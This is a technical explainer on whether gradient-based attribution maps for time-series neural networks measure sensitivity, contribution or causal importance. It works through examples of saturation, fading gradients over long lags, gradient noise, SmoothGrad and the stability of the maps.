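# Do gradient-based attributions for time-series models measure sensitivity or causal importance?

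## Four questions a gradient map might answer

Gradient-based attribution is a family of methods for explaining what a trained neural network did with one input. Each method differentiates the network's output with respect to every number in the input and converts the derivatives into one score per number. The methods became popular in image recognition, where the scores form a picture of the pixels a classifier responded to. Engineers and scientists now also apply them to networks that produce forecasts or alarms from time series, such as records from hospital monitors, power grids, aircraft and weather stations. Users usually call a reading "important" if its cell in the resulting map is bright. "Important" can refer to at least four different quantities, and two of them can rank the same pair of sensors in opposite orders.

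### From a window of readings to a map

A time-series model takes in a window of T × D readings, where each reading is the value of one of D sensors at one of the last T time steps. *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) describes a time-series classifier as a function from a T × D table to a list of class probabilities, and an attribution as a second T × D table with a score for each reading. A forecaster can be described the same way, except that it outputs a quantity such as temperature or electrical load instead of probabilities. Differentiation needs a single output number, so the user must first choose one, such as the alarm score or the forecast of one variable for one hour.

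Call that number f(x), where x is the whole window. Its partial derivative with respect to the reading of sensor d at time t is

∂f/∂x(t,d) = the limit, as ε shrinks to zero, of [f(x with ε added to x(t,d)) − f(x)] / ε

with every other reading held at its recorded value. One could estimate these derivatives by brute force, nudging one reading at a time and running the model again. For 200 time steps and 50 sensors that means 10,001 runs.

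Backpropagation, the algorithm that also trains the network, computes all 10,000 derivatives in one forward pass and one backward pass. The forward pass stores every intermediate value. The backward pass starts at the output, whose derivative with respect to itself is 1, and works towards the inputs. It multiplies by the local derivative of each operation and adds the results wherever one value feeds several later operations. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) works through the function y = ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂) at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5. Because x₂ appears in both the product and the sine, its derivative has two parts. The product contributes 2 and the sine contributes −cos 5, about −0.28, so the total is about 1.72. The same backward pass gives 1/2 + 5 = 5.5 for x₁.

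According to the survey, computing the gradient takes less than six times as much computation as running the function once, and typically two to three times as much. The textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives four to five times as a common figure. The multiple does not grow with the number of inputs, a property that *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) calls the cheap gradient principle and that matters more than the exact figure. The software must also keep intermediate values in memory or recompute them, and each additional output needs its own backward pass.

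The saliency map is the table of these derivatives. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) introduced it for image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, reasoning from linear models. If a class score is a weighted sum of pixels plus a constant, the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but near any given image a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it with a linear function whose weights are the partial derivatives. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute values of these derivatives, and for colour images they kept only the largest of the three channel values at each pixel.

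They also differentiated the raw class score rather than the probability computed from all the scores. In the same paper, they generated images that maximise a class score, and explained that they avoided the probability there because it can rise just because the scores of other classes fall. The same choice arises for an alarm model with several fault classes, where a map of the probability of "pump fault" mixes evidence for a pump fault with evidence against a valve fault.

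For a sensor network, the map has sensors down one side and time along the other. Schlegel and Keim (2021), in *Time Series Model Attribution Visualizations as Explanations*, reviewed the ways researchers draw it: some colour the line of the plotted signal, some put coloured rectangles behind the line, and some show only the grid of scores, without the signal. They concluded that heatmaps that work on photographs are hard to read on time series, even for experts, partly because a high score is often right next to a negligible one. Few people expect a model of a slowly varying signal to depend on the 14:05 reading and ignore the 14:06 one.

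### Two sensors, one forecast

A very small model is enough to separate the four quantities. Suppose it forecasts tomorrow's hours of sunshine from two readings: a, the fraction of the sky that is clear, and b, the pressure on a barometer in hectopascals above 960. The model is

forecast = 2a + 0.1b

and today a = 0.5 and b = 40 (a pressure of 1,000 hectopascals), so the forecast is 5 hours.

- Sensitivity is the change in the output per unit of a very small change in one reading, in other words the partial derivative. It is 2 for a and 0.1 for b.
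- Contribution is one reading's share of the difference between the output and a reference output. From a reference where both readings are zero, a contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1 hour and b contributes 0.1 × 40 = 4 hours. If the reference for b is 39 instead, its contribution falls to 0.1 × (40 − 39) = 0.1.
- Effect on the model is the change in the output when someone sets a reading to another value and runs the model again. Setting b to 50 raises the forecast from 5 hours to 6.
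- Effect in the world is the change in the real target when someone or something alters the measured quantity itself. Here it would be the change in tomorrow's actual sunshine if the air pressure over the station rose. The formula does not contain this number.

Sensitivity is twenty times higher for a than for b, but contribution measured from zero is four times higher for b. Moving one reference value by 39 units puts a ahead again. These results are all correct, even though they don't all rank a and b the same way.

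Adjusting a barometer shows how the last two quantities differ. The Royal Meteorological Society tells owners to turn the screw on the back until the needle matches the pressure at the nearest Met Office station. If an owner turns it too far and the needle reads 10 hectopascals too high, the forecast rises by an hour of sunshine, but the amount of sunshine tomorrow doesn't change.

In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) make the same point about the first two quantities with an investment example. Their model predicts capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. With $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, an extra dollar adds more to the prediction if it goes into the second, yet the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000. (The paper gives the second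 investment's share as $1,000, but its total requires $10,000.) They call sensitivities "local" attributions and contributions "global" ones. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) follows this usage and adds that the two kinds should be compared separately. Many other papers use "global" for a description of the model's behaviour over a whole dataset, and under that usage both quantities are local.

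Sensitivity and contribution can disagree even when neither is large. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of climate applications, uses the function sin(x₁) + cos(x₂) at the point (0, 0), where the output is 1. The sensitivities are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The study gives the contributions as 0 and 1, because the sine term is zero there and the cosine term supplies the whole output. But contributions depend on the reference output, which the study takes to be zero. If the reference is instead the output at (0, 0), the point under study, there is no difference to divide between the inputs and both contributions are zero.

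Whether to use contributions or sensitivities depends on the question. Ancona and colleagues think people usually want contributions from an explanation, and that sensitivities are useful for finding out how to change an input to get a desired change in output. Contributions do seem right for explaining why today's forecast is 5 hours when yesterday's was 3. A maintenance engineer who wants to know which sensor's drift would spoil the forecast soonest needs the sensitivities and some idea of how far each sensor is likely to drift.

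### Units, signs and sums

A sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input, while a contribution is measured in units of output alone. A saliency map with a barometer in one row and a cloud camera in the next therefore depends on the units used for each input. If the station starts recording pressure in pascals, b becomes 4,000, its coefficient becomes 0.001, and a cell that was already dim almost vanishes from the map. The forecasts do not change, and the contribution is still 0.001 × 4,000 = 4.

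One common remedy is to express each sensitivity per standard deviation of its sensor. This happens automatically when the model takes in standardised readings (mean subtracted, then divided by the standard deviation) and the user differentiates with respect to them. If a has a standard deviation of 0.3 and b has one of 10, the sensitivities become 0.6 and 1, and the barometer now ranks higher. These values are reasonable to plot, but they combine how steeply the model responds with how much the sensor usually varies, and a caption ought to mention both.

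Moving the zero point has the opposite effect. With plain pressure p in place of b, the same model is 2a + 0.1p − 96. The sensitivity to pressure is still 0.1, but pressure's contribution from zero rises from 4 hours to 100, measured against an absurd reference forecast of −96 hours in a vacuum. The constant −96 is a third parameter, and a map with two cells has no room for it. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) uses this count to prove that no saliency map can satisfy both a local and a global notion of attribution, since a linear model of D inputs has D + 1 parameters and D scores cannot summarise it.

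Taking absolute values removes the direction of a reading's influence. In a map of an overheating alarm, a temperature reading that pushes the score up and a coolant-flow reading that holds it down appear in the same colour. For this reason, Ancona and colleagues left saliency maps out of their comparison of methods. The practice has continued. Jang and colleagues list eight earlier methods, most of them designed for time series, that report only the size of a reading's influence.

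Taking absolute values can make sensitivities and contributions look more alike than they are. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a small network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations used as the standard toy model of chaotic weather, and computed several kinds of attribution for the same forecasts. Sensitivities and the simplest contribution scores were practically uncorrelated when the signs were kept (−0.08 to 0.02), but the correlation rose to as much as 0.35 when the signs were dropped.

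Summing over outputs can be worse, because effects on different outputs can cancel. For example, a model might forecast electricity demand for each of the next 24 hours, and increasing one reading might shift forecast demand from six o'clock to eight o'clock. If the derivatives are −3 for six o'clock and +3 for eight o'clock, the derivative of total demand is zero. Class probabilities are an extreme case because they always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero for every reading in every window, whatever the model has learned.

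Higgs and colleagues avoid this cancellation by differentiating each output separately and then adding the absolute values. They note that this takes a lot of computation when there are many outputs, so many studies collapse the outputs to one number before the backward pass and risk missing finer structure. Adding the absolute values can also hide which output a variable influences. In one of their attributions, most of the importance of the variable y came from its influence on the forecast of z, which the summed scores did not show. Collapsing the map over sensors loses similar detail. When applied to a sensor network, the colour-channel rule of Simonyan and colleagues keeps only the largest score at each time step, so the map shows when something mattered but not which sensor it was.

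### Gradient times input, and relevance propagation

Multiplying each partial derivative by the reading's own value gives the score known as gradient times input:

score(t,d) = x(t,d) × ∂f/∂x(t,d)

For the sunshine model, gradient times input gives 1 for a and 4 for b, exactly their contributions relative to zero. For a nonlinear model it is an approximation. By Taylor expansion, f(x) − f(0) is roughly the sum of these products, so the method divides the difference between the actual output and the output for a window of zeros among the inputs, as if the slope at x held all the way to zero. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that, if the model is smooth enough, gradient times input plus a remainder equals any attribution that adds up to the output difference, gives nothing to inputs the model ignores, and treats sums of models consistently. The remainder is zero for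 a linear model.

The window of zeros is easy to forget because the user never chooses it. What "zero" means depends on preprocessing. Suppose the mean of b in the training data is 39 and the software subtracts it before the model sees the reading. Gradient times input then gives the barometer 0.1 hours instead of 4, for the same weather and the same forecast. Higgs and colleagues think the mean is often a sensible reference, but they consider the raw zero of the Lorenz system a poor one because the system never visits it. The mean may not be a realistic state either. A reading equal to the reference always scores zero, even when that value is informative, as an empty rain gauge is during a drought. Integrated gradients, a related method that averages the slope along a path, at least requires the user to state the reference.

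Layer-wise relevance propagation is the other method that regularly appears alongside these two. It treats the output value as relevance and distributes it back through the network layer by layer. Each unit's relevance is divided among the units feeding it, in proportion to what each contributed (its activation times the connecting weight) to the unit's total input. A small constant ε in the denominator keeps the shares from becoming very large when that total is close to zero. Ancona and colleagues proved that this ε version equals gradient times input for networks built only from rectified linear units, which pass positive values on unchanged and output zero otherwise. With sigmoid units it can break down numerically, and the gates of recurrent networks need modified rules. Other versions treat positive and negative shares differently. The α1β0 rule, for example, passes back only positive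 shares, and in the Lorenz experiment its scores correlated at 0.68 with gradient times input, against 0.95 for the ε rule. The choice of rule also determines an implicit reference, so a description of the method is incomplete unless it names the rule.

### Interventions, and which system they change

Statisticians distinguish seeing a value from setting it. In Judea Pearl's notation, do(b = 50) means that someone sets b to 50, whatever it would otherwise have been. Seeing b = 50 is also evidence about the sky, because high pressure tends to come with clear skies. Suppose that on past days with b = 50 the clear fraction a averaged 0.8. The average forecast on those days was 2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 50 = 6.6 hours. Under do(b = 50) today, a stays at 0.5 and the forecast is 6 hours. The 0.6-hour difference comes from the clearer skies on those past days, since b contributes 5 hours in both cases.

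*Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) treats a trained network as a causal system in this sense, with the inputs as causes and the output as the effect. For a single recorded window u, the individual causal effect of do(xᵢ = α) is the output with reading i set to α, minus the recorded output. If α is the recorded value plus a small amount ε, this effect divided by ε approaches the partial derivative of the output with respect to reading i as ε shrinks to zero. In the sunshine model, do(b = 40.01) raises b by 0.01 and the forecast by 0.001, to 5.001, which gives 0.001 / 0.01 = 0.1. A sensitivity is therefore already the causal effect, per unit of change, of a very small intervention on one input of the model.

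Chattopadhyay and colleagues say that gradients fail to capture causal influence. Their objection, which explains the apparent conflict with their own derivation, is that an effect computed on one window depends on the other readings in it. For a model y = ab, the derivative with respect to a is 5 when b is 5 and 100 when b is 100. They prefer an average causal effect, computed by setting one input to a given value, averaging the output over the other inputs, and then subtracting the average over all the values that input might take. Both measures concern the model, but the gradient helps explain one alarm, while the average causal effect describes the model's general behavior.

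A partial derivative can stand in for an intervention only if the inputs do not cause one another. The derivative holds all the other inputs fixed, whereas an intervention fixes only the input it sets and lets anything downstream respond. Time series seem to violate this condition, because today's pressure influences tomorrow's. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, remove much of the difficulty by distinguishing the true quantity from the number given to the algorithm. The two normally coincide, but a hypothetical intervention can change the number without changing the true quantity. Changing one cell of a recorded window changes no other cell, so one can compute effects on the model without knowing what causes what in the world. For the same reason, the results do not reveal those causes. As Janzing and colleagues put it, the causality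 in question is "only about causality of this technical input / output system".

The condition can still fail when the software computes one model input partly from another. Suppose the sunshine model has a third input, the mean of the last 24 hourly barometer readings, with a coefficient of 0.48. Raising the latest reading by one unit now raises the forecast by 0.1 directly and by 0.48/24 = 0.02 through the mean. A saliency map over the model's three inputs shows 0.1 in the barometer's cell, but an error of one unit in the latest raw reading moves the forecast by 0.12. Differentiating with respect to the raw record, with the averaging step included in the function, gives 0.12.

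Forecasters that use their own output as input raise the same problem in a stronger form. Suppose a model predicts each hour's value as 0.8 times the previous one and runs twice to forecast two hours ahead. If the one-hour forecast is treated as a separate input and held fixed, the two-hour forecast has zero sensitivity to the last measurement. If the one-hour forecast can change with that measurement, the sensitivity is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Chattopadhyay and colleagues account for such feedback by setting the reading to its new value in every training sequence, running the network forward from there, and computing their averages from the altered runs.

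They tried this on a recurrent network trained on NASA flight records, in which each output served as the next input. In one anomalous flight, according to the flight data report, the runway was slippery, the pilot could not brake in time, and the aircraft accelerated steeply after touchdown. For lateral acceleration 60 seconds after touchdown, the method found strong effects from lateral and longitudinal acceleration, pitch and roll over the preceding seven seconds. A normal flight showed no particular pattern, and integrated gradients separated the two flights less sharply. The authors read this as strong agreement with the report. However, the comparison covers only two flights, and the agreement is weaker than that suggests because the report lists a wet surface and late braking as causes, while the map's four variables are all motions of the aircraft. Setting the recorded roll to another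 value would change the network's next prediction, but it would not have changed the runway conditions that the report lists as a cause.

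## When the gradient misleads: saturation, long time lags and noise

A partial derivative describes how the model's output responds to a vanishingly small change in one reading. People usually ask about larger changes, such as a thermometer that fails and outputs zero, or a bearing that runs ten degrees hotter than yesterday. The derivative predicts the effect of these changes well if the model's response is nearly linear over that range, but a neural network's response often curves within it. The map can then show a reading that matters as dark and one that barely matters as bright, even though every derivative is correct. Some maps that look wrong, however, describe the model accurately.

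### Saturation

Suppose an alarm model takes in one reading x and outputs the probability of a fault,

p = s(4(x − 1)), where s(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function s is the logistic function, which climbs from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. At x = 3 its argument is 8 and p is 0.9997. The derivative of p with respect to x is 4p(1 − p), or about 0.0013. Setting x to 0 lowers p to 0.018, a drop of 0.98. Gradient times input assumes the slope at x = 3 holds all the way to 0, so it gives a drop of 3 × 0.0013 = 0.004, about 240 times too small. The gradient is near zero because the output has levelled off, even though the alarm depends entirely on this reading.

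The slope is steepest at x = 1, where p is 0.5 and the derivative is 1. Saliency maps of this probability are therefore bright for borderline windows and dark for clear alarms. Rounding can make the dark maps blank. In single precision, s(z) rounds to exactly 1 once z passes about 17, and the usual formula for its derivative, s(1 − s), then returns zero.

A common remedy is to differentiate the pre-logistic score z = 4(x − 1) instead of the probability. Its slope is 4 everywhere, so changing x from 3 to 0 lowers the score by 4 × 3 = 12, from 8 to −4. Simonyan and colleagues use this raw score, but Jang and colleagues define their attributions on the probability of the predicted class.

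For a two-class alarm, the choice matters less than one might expect. By the chain rule,

∂p/∂x(t,d) = p(1 − p) × ∂z/∂x(t,d)

and the factor p(1 − p) is the same for every reading in the window. The two maps differ only in overall brightness, and software that scales each map to its own brightest cell will draw them identically. The choice does matter when someone compares maps from different windows. It also matters with several fault classes, because there is then no single shared factor.

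The pre-logistic score is the logarithm of the odds of a fault, so a rise from −4 to 8 counts the same as a rise from 8 to 20, even though the first turns the alarm on and the second changes the probability by only 0.0003. To find out whether the alarm would have gone off without a certain reading, someone still has to compare the score recomputed without that reading to the alarm threshold.

Saturation inside the network is more serious, because it can change how readings rank within one map, and choosing a different output does not fix it. For example, a model might compute a pre-logistic score of 10 tanh(v) + 0.5u, where v is a vibration reading, u is a temperature reading, and tanh levels off at −1 and 1. At v = 5 and u = 2, the derivative is 0.0018 for vibration and about 275 times larger, 0.5, for temperature, so the gradient ranks temperature first. But setting vibration to zero lowers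 the score by about 10, compared with 1 for temperature.

Two sensors can also saturate a unit together. Suppose a model adds two thermometer readings, a and b, and caps the output at 1. If both readings are 1, both derivatives are zero. Setting either reading to zero also leaves the output at 1, so even a change this large, made to one sensor at a time, doesn't show that the output depends on them. Setting both to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0.

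Some networks contain units whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) describes a forecaster with gates that are either open or closed when the model is in use, and a small change in a gate's input almost never flips it. The experimenters replaced each hard gate with a smooth one to compute saliency maps and integrated gradients, so those attributions explain a model similar to the deployed forecaster, not the forecaster itself. Occlusion, which replaces a block of readings and runs the model again, did not require smooth gates.

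In the same experiments, the gradient can also vanish because it is taken of half the sum of the squared forecasts. The derivative of ½ŷ² is ŷ times the derivative of ŷ, so an hour with a forecast of zero adds nothing to the map, however strongly that forecast depends on the readings. If the model works with standardised values, these are the hours forecast to be average.

Integrated gradients is the usual gradient-based remedy for saturation because its path from the baseline can include the steep region around x = 1.

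### Long time lags

Maps of recurrent networks are often bright for the last few time steps and dark for everything older. A recurrent network carries a state h forward, computing each h(t) from the previous state h(t − 1) and the new readings x(t), and it produces its output y from the last state h(T). A reading at time t can reach the output only through all the states in between, so its derivative is a product:

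∂y/∂x(t) = ∂y/∂h(T) × ∂h(T)/∂h(T−1) × … × ∂h(t+1)/∂h(t) × ∂h(t)/∂x(t)

Each extra step of lag adds one factor. If the factors are all below 1, the derivative shrinks geometrically as the reading gets older.

A small gradient for an old reading can describe the model accurately. Let h(t) = 0.9h(t − 1) + x(t), with h(T) as the output. The derivative for a reading 50 steps old is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. Because the model is linear, raising that reading by one unit raises the output by about 0.005, and raising it by 100 units raises the output by about 0.5. The reading has little effect on the output, so a dark cell represents it correctly.

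Dark cells that do not stand out on a heatmap can still have a large combined effect. In the same model, each of the 30 readings between 20 and 49 steps old has a sensitivity of 0.12 or less, against 1 for the newest reading, but their sensitivities add up to 1.16. A sensor that ran one unit too high throughout that period would therefore move the output more than a one-unit error in the newest reading.

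Long short-term memory networks, or LSTMs, are recurrent networks that learn how much to forget. They keep a memory c and update it as

c(t) = f(t) × c(t−1) + i(t) × c̃(t)

Here c̃(t) is the proposed new content, the input gate i(t) controls how much of it enters, and the forget gate f(t), a number between 0 and 1, controls how much of the old memory stays. The direct derivative of c(T) with respect to c(t), through the memory, is the product of the forget gates in between. Over fifty steps, this product is about 0.005 if every gate is 0.9 and 0.61 if every gate is 0.99.

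Ismail, Gunady and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019). They argued that the terms passing through the network's weight matrices shrink toward zero if the largest eigenvalue is below 1, leaving the gradient to depend on the forget gate. Their simplified formula exaggerates the decay because it includes the output gate and the slope of a tanh at every step. On the direct path through the memory, those two factors apply only once, when the network reads the memory out.

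One test of this problem used artificial data with 100 features and 100 time steps. Each example began as random noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Positive examples then had 1 added to the values in a box covering certain features and times, and negative examples had 1 subtracted. Nothing outside the box could help a classifier, so a good attribution map for an accurate classifier should highlight values inside it. A score from 0 to 1 measured the overlap between the map and the data.

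With the box in the first 30 steps, the LSTM's accuracy was 53.4%, barely above guessing. The overlap was 0.000, as it should be for a model that had not learned to use the early readings. With the box between steps 30 and 70, accuracy rose to 98.6%, so the model must have used the planted readings, but its map did not show them and the overlap was still 0.000. With the box in the last 30 steps, accuracy was 100% and the overlap was 0.019.

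The low figures are partly due to the overlap score's dependence on the scale of the map. The score compares the absolute reading with the saliency in each cell, then divides the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. Dividing every derivative by 1,000 would push the score towards zero without changing the ranking of any cell. Even a map that marked exactly the planted cells with ones would score far below 1, since the noise outside the box has an average absolute value of about 0.8. The best score for any model in these single-box tests was 0.124.

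Gradients fading with lag can't alone explain some of the paper's extra results either. One variant averaged the LSTM's states over all time steps before classifying, which gives every step a short path to the output. It reached 99.9% accuracy on the early boxes with an overlap of only 0.007. Averaging over 100 steps divides each short-path derivative by 100, which alone would lower the overlap. A large box can also control the output through very small derivatives. If it held 2,000 readings with a derivative of 0.001 each, changing them all from −1 to 1 would move the output by 4.

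Brain scans gave better evidence that an LSTM's map can leave out readings the LSTM uses. Ismail and colleagues trained classifiers to tell which task a person was doing in a scanner, using recordings in which a rest period followed the task. Models trained on the rest periods alone did no better than chance, but more than 70% of the top tenth of the LSTM's map lay in the rest period. Removing that top tenth cut the LSTM's accuracy by 2%, while removing the readings highlighted by a different model's map cut it by 6%.

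Their remedy was that other model, an LSTM that can look back over all the readings so far at every step. This gives early readings a direct path to the output, and the model classified the early boxes with 100% accuracy. Although it is a better model for that task, an engineer who has to explain an alarm from an LSTM already in service can't do so by training a different model and explaining that one.

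A fading map can also suggest that the model suits its data badly. *The Cost of Long Memory* (Song, 2026) studied recurrences in which each step multiplies the difference between two states by at most ρ, where ρ is below 1. The average weight such a forecaster puts on the unpredictable part of the reading j steps back is at most a constant times ρ^(j−1). If the influence of the past on the process decays at a matching exponential rate, the model can fit the process almost exactly. If that influence falls off more slowly, as a power of the lag, the forecast error cannot approach zero unless ρ approaches 1. When ρ stays below that limit on such data, the map's dark cells describe the model accurately, but the forecasts are worse than they could be.

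State-space models, a newer family of sequence models that includes Mamba, also carry a state forward, usually multiplying each part of it by a number between 0 and 1. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (2025), Wang, Cai and colleagues proved that the derivative of such a layer's output with respect to an old input falls exponentially with the lag. They found this decay in Mamba models of several sizes, both before and throughout training.

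They also tested whether the small derivatives are misleading by changing old inputs. They fed 32 × 32 images to the models as sequences of 1,024 pixels and replaced some pixels with noise. Corrupting the last 32 pixels cut Mamba's accuracy from 67.4% to 12.6%, while corrupting the first 32 cut it only to 65.8%. The top row of the image seems informative, since corrupting those first 32 pixels cut a transformer's accuracy from 58.0% to 44.7%, while corrupting the last 32 cut it only to 53.5%. So Mamba's small derivatives for old inputs seem to describe the model correctly, at least on images. Another change to the model, fixing one part of the state's multiplier at 1 so that it never fades, raised a two-layer Mamba's average score on a recall task from 72% to 84%.

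Transformers connect every time step to the output through attention, so their gradients need not pass through a long product, but this does not guarantee a good saliency map. *Learning Temporal Saliency for Time Series Forecasting with Cross-Scale Attention* (2025) compared forecasters on synthetic data with known important time steps. The attention weights of one transformer, PatchTST, roughly matched those steps, while those of another, iTransformer, did not. Attention weights are not gradients, however, so the comparison does not show how well saliency maps of the same models would have matched.

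In newer designs, an old input's influence may fade at a different rate. *Sessa* (2026), which combines attention with a feedback recursion, derives a polynomial decay. If influence falls as 1/lag, it is 0.005 at lag 200, whereas a factor of 0.9 per step would leave less than a billionth. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), a study of image models, notes that few researchers have thoroughly examined explanation methods for Mamba, and that several of Mamba's components, including its multiplicative gates, cause problems for layer-wise relevance propagation. Engineers using a recent architecture should therefore measure how fast influence fades instead of assuming it from the model's family.

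### Noise

Saliency maps often look speckled, with a strongly positive cell next to a strongly negative one. A model can produce this pattern while making smooth, sensible forecasts. Take

f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x)

When x increases by 1, the function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) increases by 1, give or take 0.02. Its derivative, 1 + 10 cos(1000x), ranges from −9 to 11, and falls from 11 at x = 0 to about −9 at x = 0.003. The sine term is too small to see on a plot of the output, but its slope reaches ten times that of the trend. Training does little to remove such wobbles, because it usually penalises errors in the output and not in the slope. If the true relation is the straight line y = x, the sine term adds only 0.00005 to the mean squared error.

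*SmoothGrad* (2017) introduced the standard remedy, which is to add random noise to the input many times, compute the gradient for each noisy copy, and average the results:

SmoothGrad = (1/n) × sum over k of ∂f/∂x evaluated at x + εₖ

Each εₖ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The user chooses σ and the number of copies n. The paper recommends noise of 10% to 20%, but notes that the best level depends on the input. It reports little visible change beyond 50 copies. These results are based on visual inspection of images.

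For the wobbly function, the average gradient over very many copies is 1 + 10 cos(1000x) × e^(−(1000σ)²/2). At σ = 0.001, this average still ranges from about −5 to 7. At σ = 0.003 it stays between 0.89 and 1.11, and at σ = 0.01 it is 1 for all practical purposes. Fifty copies are too few to estimate it well. At σ = 0.01 the individual gradients have a standard deviation of about 7, so an average of 50 has a standard error of 1, as large as the value being estimated. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes about 5,000 copies.

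A wider σ also makes SmoothGrad average the slope over a larger neighbourhood. For the saturated alarm at x = 3, SmoothGrad with σ = 1 gives about 0.07 instead of 0.0013, because some of the noisy copies land on the steep part of the curve. This average may be more useful than the exact slope, but it is no longer the sensitivity at the recorded reading. *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) shows that SmoothGrad is approximately the plain gradient plus higher-order derivatives multiplied by powers of σ. With one input, the first extra term is σ²/2 times the third derivative. For a smooth function, this series is another way of writing the average slope, although the paper concludes from it that SmoothGrad doesn't smooth the gradient.

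Ye (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, found a corresponding trade-off in theory and in experiments on images. More smoothing made maps more stable to changes in the training data and the randomness of training, but less faithful to the plain gradient. No value of σ is best for both stability and faithfulness, so a caption should state the value used.

The noise level σ is harder to choose for sensor data than for images. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) sets σ at 5% to 20% of the range of pixel values, which is the same for all pixels. Under the same rule, a flow meter that usually varies by 1 unit but once recorded a spike of 100 would get noise of 5 to 20 units. Noise can also push readings outside the range of the data. *AdaptGrad* (2024) puts the share of SmoothGrad samples that fall out of range at up to 12.6%. Even when every reading is plausible,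 noise can make the series as a whole unrealistic, as when barometric pressure jumps up or down by 8 hectopascals every minute. Setting σ for each sensor from its measurement error avoids the worst of these problems, and the averaged gradient then represents the typical slope within the sensor's own uncertainty.

### How stable are maps of sensor data?

Another way to measure the noise in a map is to disturb the readings slightly and compare the maps before and after. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do RUL explanations hold up?* for networks that estimate how many more flights a turbofan engine can make before it fails. They used data from C-MAPSS, a NASA engine simulator, and added noise of 0.05 standard deviations to every reading. The rank correlation between the old and new maps was about 0.98 for integrated gradients, for occlusion and for attention weights.

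This result is weaker evidence about saliency maps than it seems, because Nguyen and colleagues did not test plain gradients. Integrated gradients multiplies its averaged slope by the reading's distance from the baseline, and noise of this size barely changes that distance. They also point out that the noise level is a convention, not a figure from a sensor's datasheet. Stability also does not establish accuracy, since both kinds of map were equally stable, yet zeroing the top 20% of cells moved the predicted life by about 36 flights for integrated gradients and 13 for attention.

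Retraining the model changed the maps much more. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a second LSTM that differed only in its random seed, the rank correlation between the two models' maps was 0.63 for integrated gradients and 0.56 for occlusion. Each map may describe its own model correctly, but a maintenance team that retrains every month should expect the maps to highlight different sensors even if the engines haven't changed.

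An older benchmark, *Time to Focus* (Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022), did include plain gradients. It applied twelve attribution methods to convolutional classifiers on six time-series datasets and measured how much each attribution map changed when the input changed slightly, with 0 meaning no change. Saliency maps scored between 0.08 and 0.22, and occlusion between 0.02 and 0.06. Integrated gradients was much steadier than saliency on heartbeat recordings (0.05 against 0.18), but slightly less steady on engine noise (0.09 against 0.08). These figures come from a single sample per dataset, so the small differences mean little. *Time to Focus* also measured the average jump in attribution score from one time step to the next, over 100 samples. On every dataset, this jump was about two to four times larger for saliency than for occlusion.

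*CoLaX* (2026) offers a more thorough protocol, although it reports results only for its own explanation method. It adds Gaussian noise at five levels, from 0.005 to 0.1, and keeps only the cases in which the classifier's predicted label stays the same. This avoids counting a map as unstable when it changed because the classifier's decision changed. It also removes many of the borderline cases in which maps are likely to change most, so users should report how many cases they dropped. The protocol also includes shifts of 1 to 5 time steps. If an event moves three steps later, a correct map should move with it, so comparing the same cells before and after will understate the agreement.

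### When a wild gradient is right

All of these stability tests treat a map that changes a lot as a bad map. For a chaotic system, where small differences grow quickly, that can be the wrong verdict. Consider a perfect model of a quantity that follows the rule

x → 4x(1 − x)

and suppose it forecasts ten steps ahead. For starting values near 0.5, the derivative of this forecast swings between about −1,024 and 1,024 and changes sign roughly every 0.0015. A plot of it would look even worse than the plot for the wobbly function. But here a change of 0.0015 in the starting value can take the forecast from 0 to 1, its entire range. The gradient correctly shows that nobody can forecast this quantity ten steps ahead without an extremely precise measurement. Averaging it with σ = 0.01 would give a value near zero, and the map would suggest that the starting value hardly matters.

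Higgs and colleagues make this argument for weather and climate. In their Lorenz experiment, saliency was highest where neighbouring trajectories separate, as the physics requires. They warn that near tipping points an unstable explanation may reflect physical realism rather than a defect in the method. *Modular Foundation Models for Time-Series Perception in Digital Twins* (2026) instead uses the overall size of a model's derivatives as a quality measure, and treats a very high value as a sign of excessive sensitivity and possible overfitting. Both readings can be correct, depending on whether the real process is as sensitive as the model, which can't be determined from the size of the gradient alone.

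### Checking a map with finite steps

A simple test for most of these faults is to change a reading by several amounts, run the model each time, and divide the change in output by the change in the reading. If the output varies linearly with the reading, every result equals the gradient. The table shows the results for three of the examples above, with the reading lowered each time.

| Size of step | Saturated alarm, x = 3 | Linear memory, lag 50 | Wobbly function, x = 0 |
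|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.0013 | 0.0052 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 0.0014 | 0.0052 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.0016 | 0.0052 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.0052 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.0052 | 1.00 |

Under saturation, the slope grows as the step gets larger, but this may happen in only one direction. Raising x from 3 to 6 changes the alarm probability by just 0.0003, so the test should include steps both up and down. With gradient noise, the slope starts far from its final value and then settles. For the linear memory, the slope is the same at every step size, which confirms that the reading has almost no effect on the model's output.

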